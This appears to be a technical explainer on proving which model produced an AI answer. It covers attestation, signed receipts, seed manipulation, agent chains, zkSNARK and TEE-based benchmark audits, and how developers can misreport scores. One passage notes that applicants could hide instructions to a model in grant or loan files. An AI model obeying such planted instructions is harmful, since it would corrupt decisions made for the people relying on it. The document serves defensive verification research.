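| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Intel TDX | SGLang with patches and full CUDA graphs | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), mostly generation | About 1.5% |
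| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, mostly generation | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, Intel TDX | Training | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues give the throughput losses as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they divide by the slower figure. Secure Boot, which normally lets only approved software start, was switched off on their server, and they didn't measure which part of the system caused the delay.

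Asad and Grunseid found that protection hardly slows the arithmetic itself. The main processor must send the graphics processor a command for each small program it runs, and encrypting the command channel raises the time per command from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a test program that sent about 181 commands per step, protection raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. A CUDA graph avoids most of this delay by recording the whole sequence of commands in advance and submitting it at once. With one, the time per step rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds. The other main source of delay is encrypting traffic between graphics processors, which explains why eight processors lose more speed than four.

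Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, and they didn't measure the time for attestation or for starting the protected machine. But they made each comparison on the same computer with protection on and off, and they reported the configurations that performed badly as well as those that performed well. A provider that tunes its software will probably lose a few per cent of performance, far less than it would lose by producing a cryptographic proof. A customer needs to check the attestation only when it connects, so checking doesn't take longer when answers are long.

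### Trusting the chip maker, and whoever can open the server

The lender has no way to check the chip itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the chip's evidence could be worthless if the isolation has a flaw, if someone has stolen a signing key, or if someone tampered with a part before it reached the data centre. In the original PCC, Apple both made the chip and ran the service. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) concluded that users would get only limited guarantees because "Apple effectively owns the attestation keys".

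On Google's servers, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data. InfoQ (2026) points out that compromising Intel, Nvidia or Google alone would not be enough to expose that data. Apple also keeps its own permanent record of all the Google hardware in the system.

According to SecurityWeek, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed in October 2025 that someone with physical access to a server could undermine the attestation keys of current Intel and AMD processors, and therefore Nvidia's attestation, which depends on those processors. In its reply, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintains that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope for its products. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same position and planned no mitigation, and that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research.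 Nvidia, however, had claimed to protect against "anyone with physical access to the servers", according to a news report reproduced by wombatech (2025).

New microcode can't fix the memory encryption in Intel's existing chips, and AMD plans no firmware changes, according to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The available defences are therefore outside the chip. Meta said that its use of AMD's technology for WhatsApp includes protections that would stop physical attackers from impersonating its servers, according to aggregoctt's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. Apple's threat model included physical attackers from the start. Apple photographs the components of its PCC servers at high resolution, seals each server with a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks on arrival. It also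 prevents anyone from steering a particular user's requests to a particular server, so an attacker who captured one machine couldn't choose whose data to read.

That last measure is useful for privacy but doesn't help the lender, who wants to know whether the company itself is cheating. A company with its own data centre can open its own servers, a case that Intel and AMD exclude. If it rents servers from a large cloud provider, it would need the provider's help to do this, so the lender can reasonably trust the attestation more. Intel and AMD's exclusion also matters for preventing theft of model weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that calls for TEEs with physical protection at its two highest security levels. Intel and AMD say their processors don't provide this protection by themselves.

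With an open-weight model, the lender can also re-run a random sample of queries and compare the answers. A forged attestation report might hide the use of a smaller model, but that model's answers would still differ from the right model's.

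## Proof of result: tying the delivered answer to the run

Suppose the hosting company can prove that it ran the named model correctly on the loan file. The lender still needs evidence that the "decline" it received came from that run. Proof of result supplies this evidence if it establishes four conditions:

- Unaltered: the text the lender received is the text the run produced.
- For this request: the run's input was the file the lender sent.
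- Fresh: the company is replying to this request, and isn't sending an old answer with its old proof.
- Not selected: the company didn't run the model several times and deliver the answer it preferred.

Each condition can fail while the other three hold. If the company returns last week's answer to the same file, for example, the answer is unaltered and belongs to the right applicant, but it isn't fresh. This can matter even if the file hasn't changed, because the contract may now specify a new model. Selection is the hardest to rule out because every answer the company chooses from is genuine.

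### A receipt for one loan decision

A company can meet most of these conditions with a receipt, a signed record that it sends with the answer. For the loan decision, the receipt needs seven fields:

| Field | What the company could do without it | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the request | Attach the answer for another applicant | For this request |
| One-time number chosen by the lender | Send an old answer with its old receipt | Fresh |
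| Commitment to the specification | Try several models or templates and name none | Unaltered and not selected |
| Seed, or the rule that sets it | Draw again until it gets the answer it wants | Not selected |
| Hash of the output | Change "approve" to "decline" after the run | Unaltered |
| Time | Hide from outsiders when it gave the answer | Fresh, for anyone except the lender |
| Signature over all the other fields | Deny that it issued the receipt | All four |

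The lender has to choose the one-time number itself. In Song's system, the customer picks a number of at least 128 bits and the company adds one of its own. The company's number alone would not prevent replay, because the company could reuse an old one.

The request hash needs an unambiguous encoding. If the software just joins the fields, a loan of 10 thousand over 25 years and a loan of 102 thousand over 5 years both become "1025" and have the same hash. Song avoids this by recording the type and length of every field. Song's output hash also covers the reason generation stopped, so a company can't present a shortened answer as complete.

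A signature shows only that the company made these claims, or that the attested software made them if the signing key is inside protected hardware. If the model is open-weight, the lender can test the claims by running it with the seed in the receipt and comparing the output hashes. With a closed model, the company would have to supply a cryptographic proof that refers to the same request, number and output as the receipt. The time comes from the company's own clock unless an independent service adds a timestamp.

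### Text that fits a model and text the model generated

Karvonen and colleagues point out that activation checks such as TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR also accept text that the company wrote itself and then ran through the right model.

The difference between such text and text that the model generated lies in the sampler. Write yₜ for the token at position t and aₜ for the internal values there. An activation check tests only whether the values aₜ match those that the weights W produce from the input x and the tokens up to position t. For generated text, the following must also hold at every position:

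yₜ = S(F(W, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; c), s)

In words, the sampler must pick exactly this token when it uses the agreed seed.

Checking how probable the text is under the model gives evidence of intermediate strength. It excludes text the model would almost never write but leaves a huge number of alternatives. If the model had two plausible continuations at each of 300 positions, about 10⁹⁰ texts would be possible. Checking against the seed rules out nearly all of them. In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, fewer than 2 per cent of tokens didn't match, and those usually had only two or three alternatives. At that rate, a 300-token assessment would have about six open positions, and two choices at each would allow 64 acceptable texts.

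Even a complete match doesn't show which model wrote the text first. Song calls it "laundering" to generate text with a smaller model and then run the real model over it. If every token agrees with the real model's sampling rule, Song accepts this as legitimate speculative decoding. The lender loses nothing, because it gets the same text the real model would have written alone.

A proof that checks only some of the tokens is weaker. Song's default settings guarantee detection only if at least half of the generated tokens break the sampling rule. The proof checks 105 random draws from the generated tokens. If the company changed a single word in a 300-token assessment, these draws would include it about 30 per cent of the time. The company could also keep redoing the proof with new random strings until the draws missed the word. Lowering the threshold to a tenth of the tokens takes 691 draws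 and about 6.6 times as much proving work, and would catch the changed word about 90 per cent of the time on each attempt. A one-word answer is much safer because the draws will almost certainly include its only word.

### Choosing among correct answers

Consider an applicant for whom the model gives "decline" a probability of only 0.1. If the company draws once, it will probably return something else. If it tries 20 different seeds, the chance of getting "decline" at least once is:

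1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The company can then discard the other answers and send a receipt with a seed that gives "decline". When the lender repeats the run with that seed, it also gets "decline". Proof of model and proof of computation both hold, even though the company chose the outcome. With 44 draws, its chance of getting at least one "decline" rises to 99 per cent.

This takes almost no computation for a one-word answer, because the network runs once to produce the scores and the company repeats only the sampling step. A long assessment takes more because each new seed leads to different text, but the company can abandon a draft as soon as it goes in an unwanted direction.

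The lender can detect selection if it happens often. Suppose 30 applicants each have a 0.1 probability of "decline". With honest draws, about three of them would be declined. If the company tried 20 seeds for each applicant and kept a "decline" whenever one came up, about 26 would be declined. But a single applicant's "decline" is no evidence of cheating, because an honest draw produces that result one time in ten.

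The simplest remedy is to switch sampling off, because a new seed then can't change the answer. The company can still choose between tokens with nearly equal scores unless the specification fixes the arithmetic exactly. A lender has little use for varied answers and should probably ask for sampling to be off, but customers who want variety have to control the seed.

### Who sets the seed

Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers let customers set the seed for each request. This protects the lender from the company, but the lender can still manipulate the applicant's result. With an open-weight model, the lender can try seeds on its own machine and submit one that gives "decline". It can also send the same file 20 times and keep only one receipt.

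Song's system has the opposite weakness. Its random choices depend partly on a number the company adds to each request. That number prevents customers from reusing their own numbers to learn about the model's hidden scores, but the company can try several values before it answers. Song explicitly leaves this form of cheating out of scope.

The two parties can set the seed jointly. For example, they could agree on a seed between 0 and 99 as follows:

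1. The company picks 37 and sends a hiding commitment to it.
2. The lender picks 85 and sends it openly.
3. The company reveals 37, and the lender checks it against the commitment.
4. Both add the numbers and keep the last two digits of 122, so the seed is 22.

If either party picks at random, the other can't steer the result. But the company learns the seed first, after step 2. If it dislikes the answer, it can pretend the connection failed and ask to start again for another draw. The contract therefore has to treat a missing step 3 as a breach, or require the parties to resume with the same numbers.

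The order of the steps and the hiding commitment both matter. *VeriLLM* hashes the commitments of all participating machines into a joint seed, which it uses to choose the values to audit. If the machines post their commitments openly one after another, the last machine could read the others' commitments and try several values of its own before posting.

With a public source of randomness, neither party has to trust the other. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a method from the beacon project of NIST, the American standards institute. A beacon publishes random numbers at set times. Someone first publishes a statement S, and the seed is the hash of S joined to a beacon value R that appears later. For the loan, S would contain the hash of the request and the commitment to the specification. Anyone could recompute the seed, and nobody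 could have known it when the lender sent the file. Election auditors already use public randomness in a similar way to choose ballots, and the internet's standards bodies use it to choose committee members, in both cases from a list published before the draw.

A beacon doesn't prevent repeated entries. The lender could register the same application 20 times, each time with an extra space somewhere in the file, and get 20 seeds. Lim and Yong faced this problem when choosing which parts of a run to prove. Without an outside source of randomness, a cheating provider running GPT-2 needed only 12.5 milliseconds for each attempt to find a favourable choice. They conclude that a service must accept exactly one commitment per request before the random value exists. It also can't let the provider choose which beacon value to use, or treat a retry as a new request. For loans, someone would have to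 keep a register with one entry per application and be able to recognise the same applicant in two slightly different files.

### Agents that take several steps

An agent is a program in which a model uses tools and acts on what they return. Suppose a broker runs an agent that assesses loans for the lender in four steps:

1. The model reads the file and asks for the applicant's credit score.
2. A credit bureau's server returns 640.
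3. The agent retrieves the lending policy.
4. The model reads all of this and writes "decline".

Both model calls could have valid receipts even if the broker changed 640 to 540 between them. The last call would then be a correct computation on a false input. To prevent this, each receipt has to contain the hash of the one before it, and the verifier has to confirm that step 4 received exactly what the earlier steps produced. Balan and colleagues require the same of a longer chain, from the training data to the final answer. In 2025 they knew of no implementation that covered the whole chain.

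Linked hashes fix the order of the steps, but they don't show that the model received every document. The verifier also needs the rule that assembles the earlier outputs into the next prompt. Without it, the broker could retrieve the lending policy and leave it out of the prompt.

Song builds such a chain for conversations. After each turn, the company publishes a hash that covers the session, the turn number, the request, the answer, any hidden reasoning that later turns will use, and the previous turn's hash. The proof for the next turn checks that the hidden reasoning enters the prompt exactly as the rule requires. If every turn passes, the whole conversation is valid. The customer must keep the latest hash, because otherwise the company could return to an earlier turn and continue from there unnoticed.

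Every extra step gives the broker another chance to choose which results to use. It could query three credit bureaus and keep the lowest score, or repeat a search until it finds an unfavourable document. A useful record therefore numbers every step, including failed and repeated ones. Song's proofs don't cover whether a tool's output is true, so the chain can't reveal an error in the bureau's own figure.

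### Draft standards for receipts

In *Cryptographically Verifiable Inference Chain for AI Agent Computational Provenance*, Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues (2026) propose a common format for records of this kind. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards. Each entry contains the agent's identity, hashes of the model and the output, a time, a signature, and a zero-knowledge proof or a hardware attestation. The formats for both the proof and the attestation include a hash of the input. The entries form a Merkle tree, and the agent includes the root in the access token it presents to other services. A companion draft defines a record of how the content changes between steps, and the output hashes in the two records have to match.

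The format has no field for a one-time number or a seed. Krishnan and colleagues rely on the input and output hashes and a maximum age for proofs to guard against replay. If the lender sent the same file twice within that period, the company could reuse the first answer and its proof. If the company ran the model 20 times and recorded one run, the record would look complete. The draft also requires each hardware report to include a hash of the input and output, but it allows services to reuse a stored report for a while. These rules contradict each other because a stored report can't contain the hash of a new answer.

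The draft is at an early stage. Version 00 appeared in March 2026 as an informational document and was set to expire on 19 September 2026. Internet-Drafts are valid for at most six months, and the IETF says people should cite them only as work in progress.

*AFiR* (Rotzin, 2026) extends the format with receipts for tool calls. One receipt records the tool and a hash of its input before the call. A second records a hash of the output after the call and contains the first receipt's unique identifier, so nobody can attach the output to a different call unnoticed. The draft needs no special hardware because the operator signs the records, but a broker that made up a credit score of 540 could sign that as well. Rotzin's company reports that the system has handled live traffic since June 2026, but the draft offers no independent evidence. The draft also gives the size of a receipt as 384 bytes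 and that of its main type of signature as 3,309 bytes, so a receipt of that size can't include its own signature.

In *ERC-7992*, Aryaethn (2025) proposes an interface for Ethereum, a blockchain that runs small programs called smart contracts. A contract looks up a model's registered hashes and checks a zero-knowledge proof that the model gives a certain output for a committed input. Aryaethn warns that the input commitment needs a one-time number wherever replay would cause harm, but doesn't specify who picks it. If the prover does, it can prepare several valid proofs and submit the one it prefers. The proposal was still a draft in March 2026, and its sample code accepts every proof because the actual check is only a placeholder.

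### Records of encrypted web sessions

The broker in the example could avoid suspicion if the credit bureau signed its replies, but many servers don't. A web proof is a substitute that needs no change on the server. In an ordinary encrypted connection, the broker holds the session key and could forge the record. To prevent this, a web proof has the broker share the client's side of the connection with a third party, called a notary. Neither holds the whole key during the session, so the broker can't forge the reply alone.

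*VET Your Agent* (2025) applies this method to agents that use models and tools over the internet. The paper reports an overhead of roughly two to five times, and the method requires trust in the notary and in the server at the other end. In the loan case, a web proof would show that the bureau sent 640.

The same method can show that the hosting company's server sent "decline" in reply to a particular file, but not how the server produced the word. *VET Your Agent* assumes that the remote service behaves correctly and that the party running the agent is the one that might cheat. The web proof would be equally valid if the company used a smaller model or had an employee type the answer. The broker could also open 20 sessions and show the lender only one.

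### Watermarks, true answers and theorems

A watermark marks output as a provider's own, which is a different purpose from that of a receipt. Balan and colleagues explain that C2PA, a standard for media files, can attach a record to a file by hash, in which case cropping an image breaks the link, or by a watermark that survives such edits. For proof of result, the link should break at the slightest change, since replacing one word can reverse a loan decision. A watermark also doesn't identify the request, the seed or the time, and a one-word answer is too short to carry a statistical pattern.

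Proof of result also does not show that an answer is true. If a model states a falsehood, a perfect receipt will establish that the model stated it. An answer can also be demonstrably true even when nobody outside the company can verify where it came from.

For example, in October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, the proof-checking program that FlashProve's developers also used. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

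If Lean accepts a proof, and the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, readers can rely on the theorem without trusting OpenAI. But Lean would accept the same proof from a mathematician or a different model, so the check can't establish which model found the proof or whether people supplied the main idea.

To support a claim about the source, OpenAI would need a commitment to the model made before the work began and linked receipts for its runs and tool calls. It would also have to disclose the prompts, because a mathematician could have worked out the decisive step and typed it in as a hint. Outsiders would still need assurance that the record included every session and every human correction.

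Selecting one proof from a model's thousand attempts does not make it less valid, but anyone judging the model's ability needs to know about the other 999 attempts.

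## Benchmark scores and audit findings as results

Suppose the lender chose its 70-billion-parameter model because the developer reported a score of 70 per cent on a test of 500 questions about credit rules. The score is a result too, but it summarises 500 runs instead of one:

R = (1/N) Σ g(yᵢ, aᵢ), where yᵢ = S(F(W, xᵢ; c), sᵢ)

Here N is the number of questions, xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is the model's answer and aᵢ is the reference answer. The grading rule g gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To prove the score, the developer has to fix everything that can change it:

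- Weights: without a commitment, a different version of the model could take the test.
- Test items: the developer could drop hard questions, or use questions the model saw in training.
- Prompts and tools: instructions, worked examples, a search engine or a memory for earlier steps can all raise a score.
- Grading rule: in *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) report that a small Llama model scored 51.4 per cent on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Leaving out the answers that their software couldn't read raised this to 57.4 per cent.
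- Number of attempts: a model that solves a problem 30 per cent of the time will solve it 83 per cent of the time if it gets five attempts and needs only one success.

### Two scores for one model on one day

On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, reports both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

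The set-ups differed in their harness, the software that shows the model each puzzle and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness doesn't depend on the provider. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, the material from earlier steps that the model can still read.

Astra's scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent can both be genuine. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare models, while OpenAI's claim that Astra "saturates" the test fits only the higher one. A proof about Astra's weights alone would be compatible with either score, so a verifiable score has to include a hash of the harness. Customers who run Astra in their own software shouldn't expect to match either score.

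### Proving a score with secret weights

With an open-weight model, the lender can download the weights and repeat the test. For closed models, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, propose that the developer prove the score without revealing the weights. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without contacting the prover. The method works as follows:

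1. The developer converts the model into a circuit. This produces a large proving key, which the developer keeps, and a small verification key, which it publishes.
2. It runs the model on the test items in the ordinary way and records the answers.
3. For each item, it proves that weights with the hash H(W) turn this input into this answer.
4. It combines the proofs into a claim about the whole test.
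5. Later, a user who doubts an answer from the live service can challenge the provider to prove that the same H(W) produces it.

The simplest way to do step 4 is to publish all the proofs with their answers, so that anyone can calculate the score. Outsiders can also look for problems that an average hides, such as a face-recognition model that works better on white men than on other people. However, a competitor could train a copy on the published answers. The developer can prevent this with one more proof, which shows that all the others are valid and reveals only the score.

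The table gives the cost of proving one inference for some of the models that South and colleagues tested.

| Model | Parameters | Proving time | Checking time | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 MB |
| LSTM, an older kind of language model | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 0.10 seconds | 4.1 GB |
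| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small transformer | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 219 GB |

In this system, a language model needs a separate proof for every token it generates. Even if each answer were a single token, 500 questions would take nanoGPT about 16 days on one machine, and the lender's model is 280,000 times larger. The proofs can run in parallel, but each machine needs enough memory for the proving key, which South and colleagues found to be the main limit on model size.

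South and colleagues concede that the later challenge in step 5 shows the provider has a model that can produce the answer, but not that this model served it. If the answer matches exactly, the user loses nothing, as with the stored answers discussed earlier. But their system accepts answers within a tolerance, so a dishonest provider could serve a slightly different answer and still pass.

Newer proofs are much faster. In *zkLLMPoT*, the developer commits to the weights and then proves the value of the model's training objective, a measure of prediction error, on text sequences that the auditor defines. Proving took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and checking took less than half a second. At that rate, 500 sequences would take about 18 hours. But the timings cover only some of the model's operations, and a low prediction error isn't the same as a high score on credit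 questions. A proof of that score would also have to cover the grading rule.

### Audits that include the training data

Some audit questions can't be answered from the finished model alone, such as whether a developer trained an image model on a particular photographer's pictures. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduces a protocol called ZkAudit for such cases.

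In the first stage, the developer commits to all the training examples and uses public randomness to set their order in training. It then proves each training step and publishes a commitment to the final weights. In the second stage, an auditor sends a function F, such as "compare every training image with this photograph". The developer runs F on the committed data and weights, and publishes the output with a proof. The auditor learns the output and the model's architecture, but doesn't see the data or the weights.

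Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on small image classifiers and a small film-recommendation model. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds. They report these costs for complete audits:

- Checking whether the recommender ranks a film unfairly low cost $0.42 for an estimate within 5 percentage points and $10.59 for one within 1 point. The sample sizes, 600 and 14,979, correspond to 90 per cent confidence.
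- Checking the training images for copyrighted work, or for the balance of demographic groups, cost $108 on a set of 1,020 flower pictures.
- Measuring how the recommender would behave if its inputs or settings were different cost $8,456, mainly because the developer has to train the model twice and prove both runs.

These are low prices for an audit, but the models are tiny by today's standards. ZkAudit lets training start from a public pre-trained model, in which case a copyright audit covers only the data the developer added, and the photographer's pictures could still have been in the earlier training set. The protocol also doesn't rule out data poisoning, where someone plants harmful examples in the training data, because it proves only that training used the committed examples.

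### Running the test in protected hardware

According to *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), full zero-knowledge proofs suit occasional audits that must not rely on trusted hardware, while protected hardware or sampling is better for large volumes. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl and colleagues, uses protected hardware called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The developer sends encrypted weights to the TEE, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions and grading code. The TEE runs the test and signs the score together with hashes of the weights, questions and code. A public log stores the signed record.

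Neither party sees the other's secrets. This is an advantage over the basic version of South and colleagues' method, where the test items are public, so a developer could train on them. When the model later goes into service, a second TEE loads the weights and stops if their hash differs from the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the score.

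Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B. The TEE had no GPU, so they reduced the weights to four bits and generated only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. They report a cost overhead of 21.7 times relative to a GPU, but that figure uses an unprotected CPU as the baseline. According to the prices in their table, the TEE cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12.

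The design also lets a developer test a quantised copy and deploy the original, with signed evidence that the copy was made from the original. That evidence doesn't show that the two perform equally well. In the prototype, the 4-bit copy scored 51.4 per cent on MMLU and the 16-bit model 58.9, although a difference in context size may explain part of the gap.

More recent hardware removes most of the delay. In PAL*M, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) use Intel TDX with a protected Nvidia H100 to sign evaluations of models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. The signed record contains hashes of the weights, the tokenizer, the test set and the score. They report that taking these measurements adds less than 11 per cent to the time of common operations on the same protected machine. Some audits of large datasets slow down much more. Hashing each record as it was read from disk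 increased the time to calculate statistics on a collection of books from 332 to 577 minutes.

Training software usually reads records in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore multiply the records' hash values together, modulo a large prime, so hash values of 3, 5 and 7 give 105 in any order. They join each record to its position number before hashing it, so swapping the positions of two records changes the result.

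*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) extends attested audits from tests to individual decisions on grant applications. An auditor writes the questions in a benchmark, but applicants write their own applications and could hide instructions to the model in them. Loan files carry the same risk, and attestation would not stop the model from following such instructions.

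*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) sketches a way to connect a score to a service whose weights are secret. One TEE tests the weight file and signs a certificate containing the file's hash and score. The live service runs open-source software that hashes the weights it loads and includes that hash in its own attestation report. If the hashes match, the customer knows the service has loaded the weights that earned the score. So far, Imamura has built only a prototype that checks Python programs for security flaws, not one that tests models.

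### When the tested model isn't the released one

In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The model on LMArena was a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had optimised for conversation. Meta disclosed this in the small print of its announcement, but didn't release that version's weights.

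Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many custom variants and that this one was a chat-optimised version that also did well on LMArena. It added that developers could now adapt the open version themselves. Meta separately denied training on test sets. LMArena replied that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. TechCrunch reported that the released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

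A proof that the experimental model had produced every answer on LMArena would have been valid, but it was misleading to attach that model's rank to another set of weights. If LMArena's table had included a commitment to the tested weights, Meta could have opened the commitment so that anyone could compare those weights with the downloadable ones. LMArena would still have needed attestation or a cryptographic proof that Meta was running the committed weights.

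A rank on LMArena also depends on human votes, which no proof of inference covers. To verify the rank, outsiders would need a complete record of the votes and some assurance that real people cast them independently.

### The best of ten runs

Selective reporting can make a score misleading even if the developer tests exactly the model it releases. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 70 per cent and the developer runs the 500-question test ten times. If every answer is an independent draw, the standard deviation of one score is:

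√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205

Suppose a model's true accuracy on a benchmark is 70 per cent, and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. If the developer runs the benchmark ten times, the highest score will be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, or about 73 per cent. The developer could prove every answer in that run and publish a valid receipt, and the score would still be about 3 points too high.

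The gain is smaller if the model answers most questions the same way each time. Suppose it always gets 300 questions right and 100 wrong, and has an even chance of getting each of the other 100 right. Its average is still 70 per cent, but the standard deviation falls to 1 point and the best of ten runs exceeds the average by about 1.5 points. Schnabl and colleagues saw this kind of variation when they ran the same 4-bit model on three processor set-ups with 500 prompts each. The MMLU scores were 48.6, 51.4 and 52.6 per cent, and they attribute the differences to random sampling.

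A developer can also choose among models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on LMArena before it released Llama 4. Some variants may have been better than others, but the highest of 27 scores is probably due partly to luck.

Imamura warns that a developer may run many audits and show only the favourable ones, and advises customers to specify which audit they require. This stops a developer from looking for an easier test, but not from running the required test ten times. The remedy is for the developer to commit to a complete test plan beforehand, much as medical researchers register a trial before they have results:

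1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights and a plan. The plan fixes the test items, harness, settings, grading rule, number of runs and the figure it will report, such as the average of all ten runs.
2. A public log records the plan and gives it a number.
3. A randomness beacon then supplies the seeds, so nobody could have tried them in advance.
4. The developer carries out the plan and publishes a proof or attestation for every run, including failed and interrupted ones.
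5. Readers check that the published runs match the plan and that none is missing.

In the example with independent answers, the average of ten runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.65 points and no upward bias. If the test items must stay secret, the plan can contain a hiding commitment to them, which the auditor can open after the test.

The developer could still practise on the same questions in private and register only the version that did best. Fresh seeds stop the developer from reusing a lucky run, but the model may still be tuned to those questions. An auditor can prevent this by choosing new questions after the developer has committed to the weights. The log must also show every registered plan, including abandoned ones. Otherwise the developer could register one model ten times, reordering its weights each time to get a different hash, and report only the best score.

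### Inspectors inside the company

An outside inspector can check a benchmark score without new cryptography. The inspector hashes the weight files with its own software, brings the test questions, watches the company load the model and run the test, and reads the logs. It then signs a statement that gives the hash, the test plan and the score. Customers have to trust the inspector, but the company can keep its weights secret and use its normal hardware.

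After hashing the weights file, the inspector has to check that the program loads that same file. A company could show the inspector the right file while the test machine reads another, or send some questions to a larger model elsewhere. Disconnecting the machine from outside networks and measuring the weights as they load would prevent both. Even then, the inspection establishes only what ran during the test, because the company could install different weights the next day.

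In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Permanent evaluators could see failed and repeated tests that a visitor would miss, which would make selective reporting harder. To establish which model customers are using, they also need permission to hash the weights on live servers, read the deployment records and publish their findings without the company's approval.

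Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has requested aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce these powers with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

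Fairwashing is still possible when inspectors get access through an API, because the company can put a different model behind their endpoint. Article 92 doesn't mention weights, although "other technical means" could include them. The Commission can also demand records of what the company deployed and fine it for giving false information. These powers give companies a strong reason to tell the truth, but they don't technically prove that the inspected model is the one in service.

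Either kind of inspector could supply much of that proof by sampling. If 1 per cent of a company's servers run weights other than the inspected ones, hashing the loaded weights on 300 randomly chosen servers gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The inspector has to choose the servers itself, from a complete list, and arrive unannounced. It could also buy answers through a customer account that the company can't recognise as the inspector's. It would then obtain the seeds and re-run the requests on the inspected weights with a method such as Token-DiFR.

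## From a tested model to a trusted answer

A test describes how a model did on questions that somebody has already asked it. The lender wants to know how far to trust the next answer. Suppose an auditor ran the 70-billion-parameter model on 1,000 old loan files, and its recommendations matched those of an expert panel on 960 of them. Let C be a commitment to the weights and configuration that the auditor tested. A month later, the hosting company returns "decline" for a new applicant. To treat that answer as 96 per cent reliable, the lender has to accept six premises:

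1. The findings describe the model with commitment C.
2. This answer's run used the model with commitment C.
3. The run met its specification.
4. The delivered answer is that run's output.
5. The specification covers everything that shaped the answer.
6. What the auditor found in testing holds for this input.

If all six are true, the lender can rely on the answer as far as the tests suggest.

### What supports each premise

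Linking the findings to the commitment C requires proof of model at the time of the test. The link fails if the developer showed the auditor one model and committed to another, or if the auditor used a different prompt template from the one in C. The best safeguard is for the auditor to hash the files it tests, or to run the test in protected hardware that signs the score and the commitment together.

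The live answer needs its own proof of model, because the company could display the audit of the large model while serving an 8-billion-parameter model. If the weights are open, the lender can re-run the request. Otherwise, it needs a cryptographic proof or an attestation report that names C.

Proof of computation supports the claim that the run met its specification. A compiler fault would make that claim false, as would an employee typing in a "decline". Re-running the computation with the agreed seed exposes both, except when the check allows a tolerance and two tokens have nearly equal scores.

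The company needs proof of result to show that the delivered answer is the run's output. A gateway that mixes up two applicants breaks the link between the run and the answer. The remedy is a signed receipt with a seed that neither side controls.

None of the three guarantees shows that the specification is complete. Suppose the specification allows the company's software to add "relevant documents" to the prompt without identifying them. The software adds an outdated lending policy, the model follows it, and every proof is valid. The lender can ask for a record of the exact tokens that reached the network and the source of each part. Even a complete specification may not express what the lender wants. Allen and colleagues distinguish a user's intent from the program meant to carry it out. The lender intends to lend to people who will repay, while the program applies a written policy. A certificate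 that the output came from the program can't show that the policy selects people who will repay.

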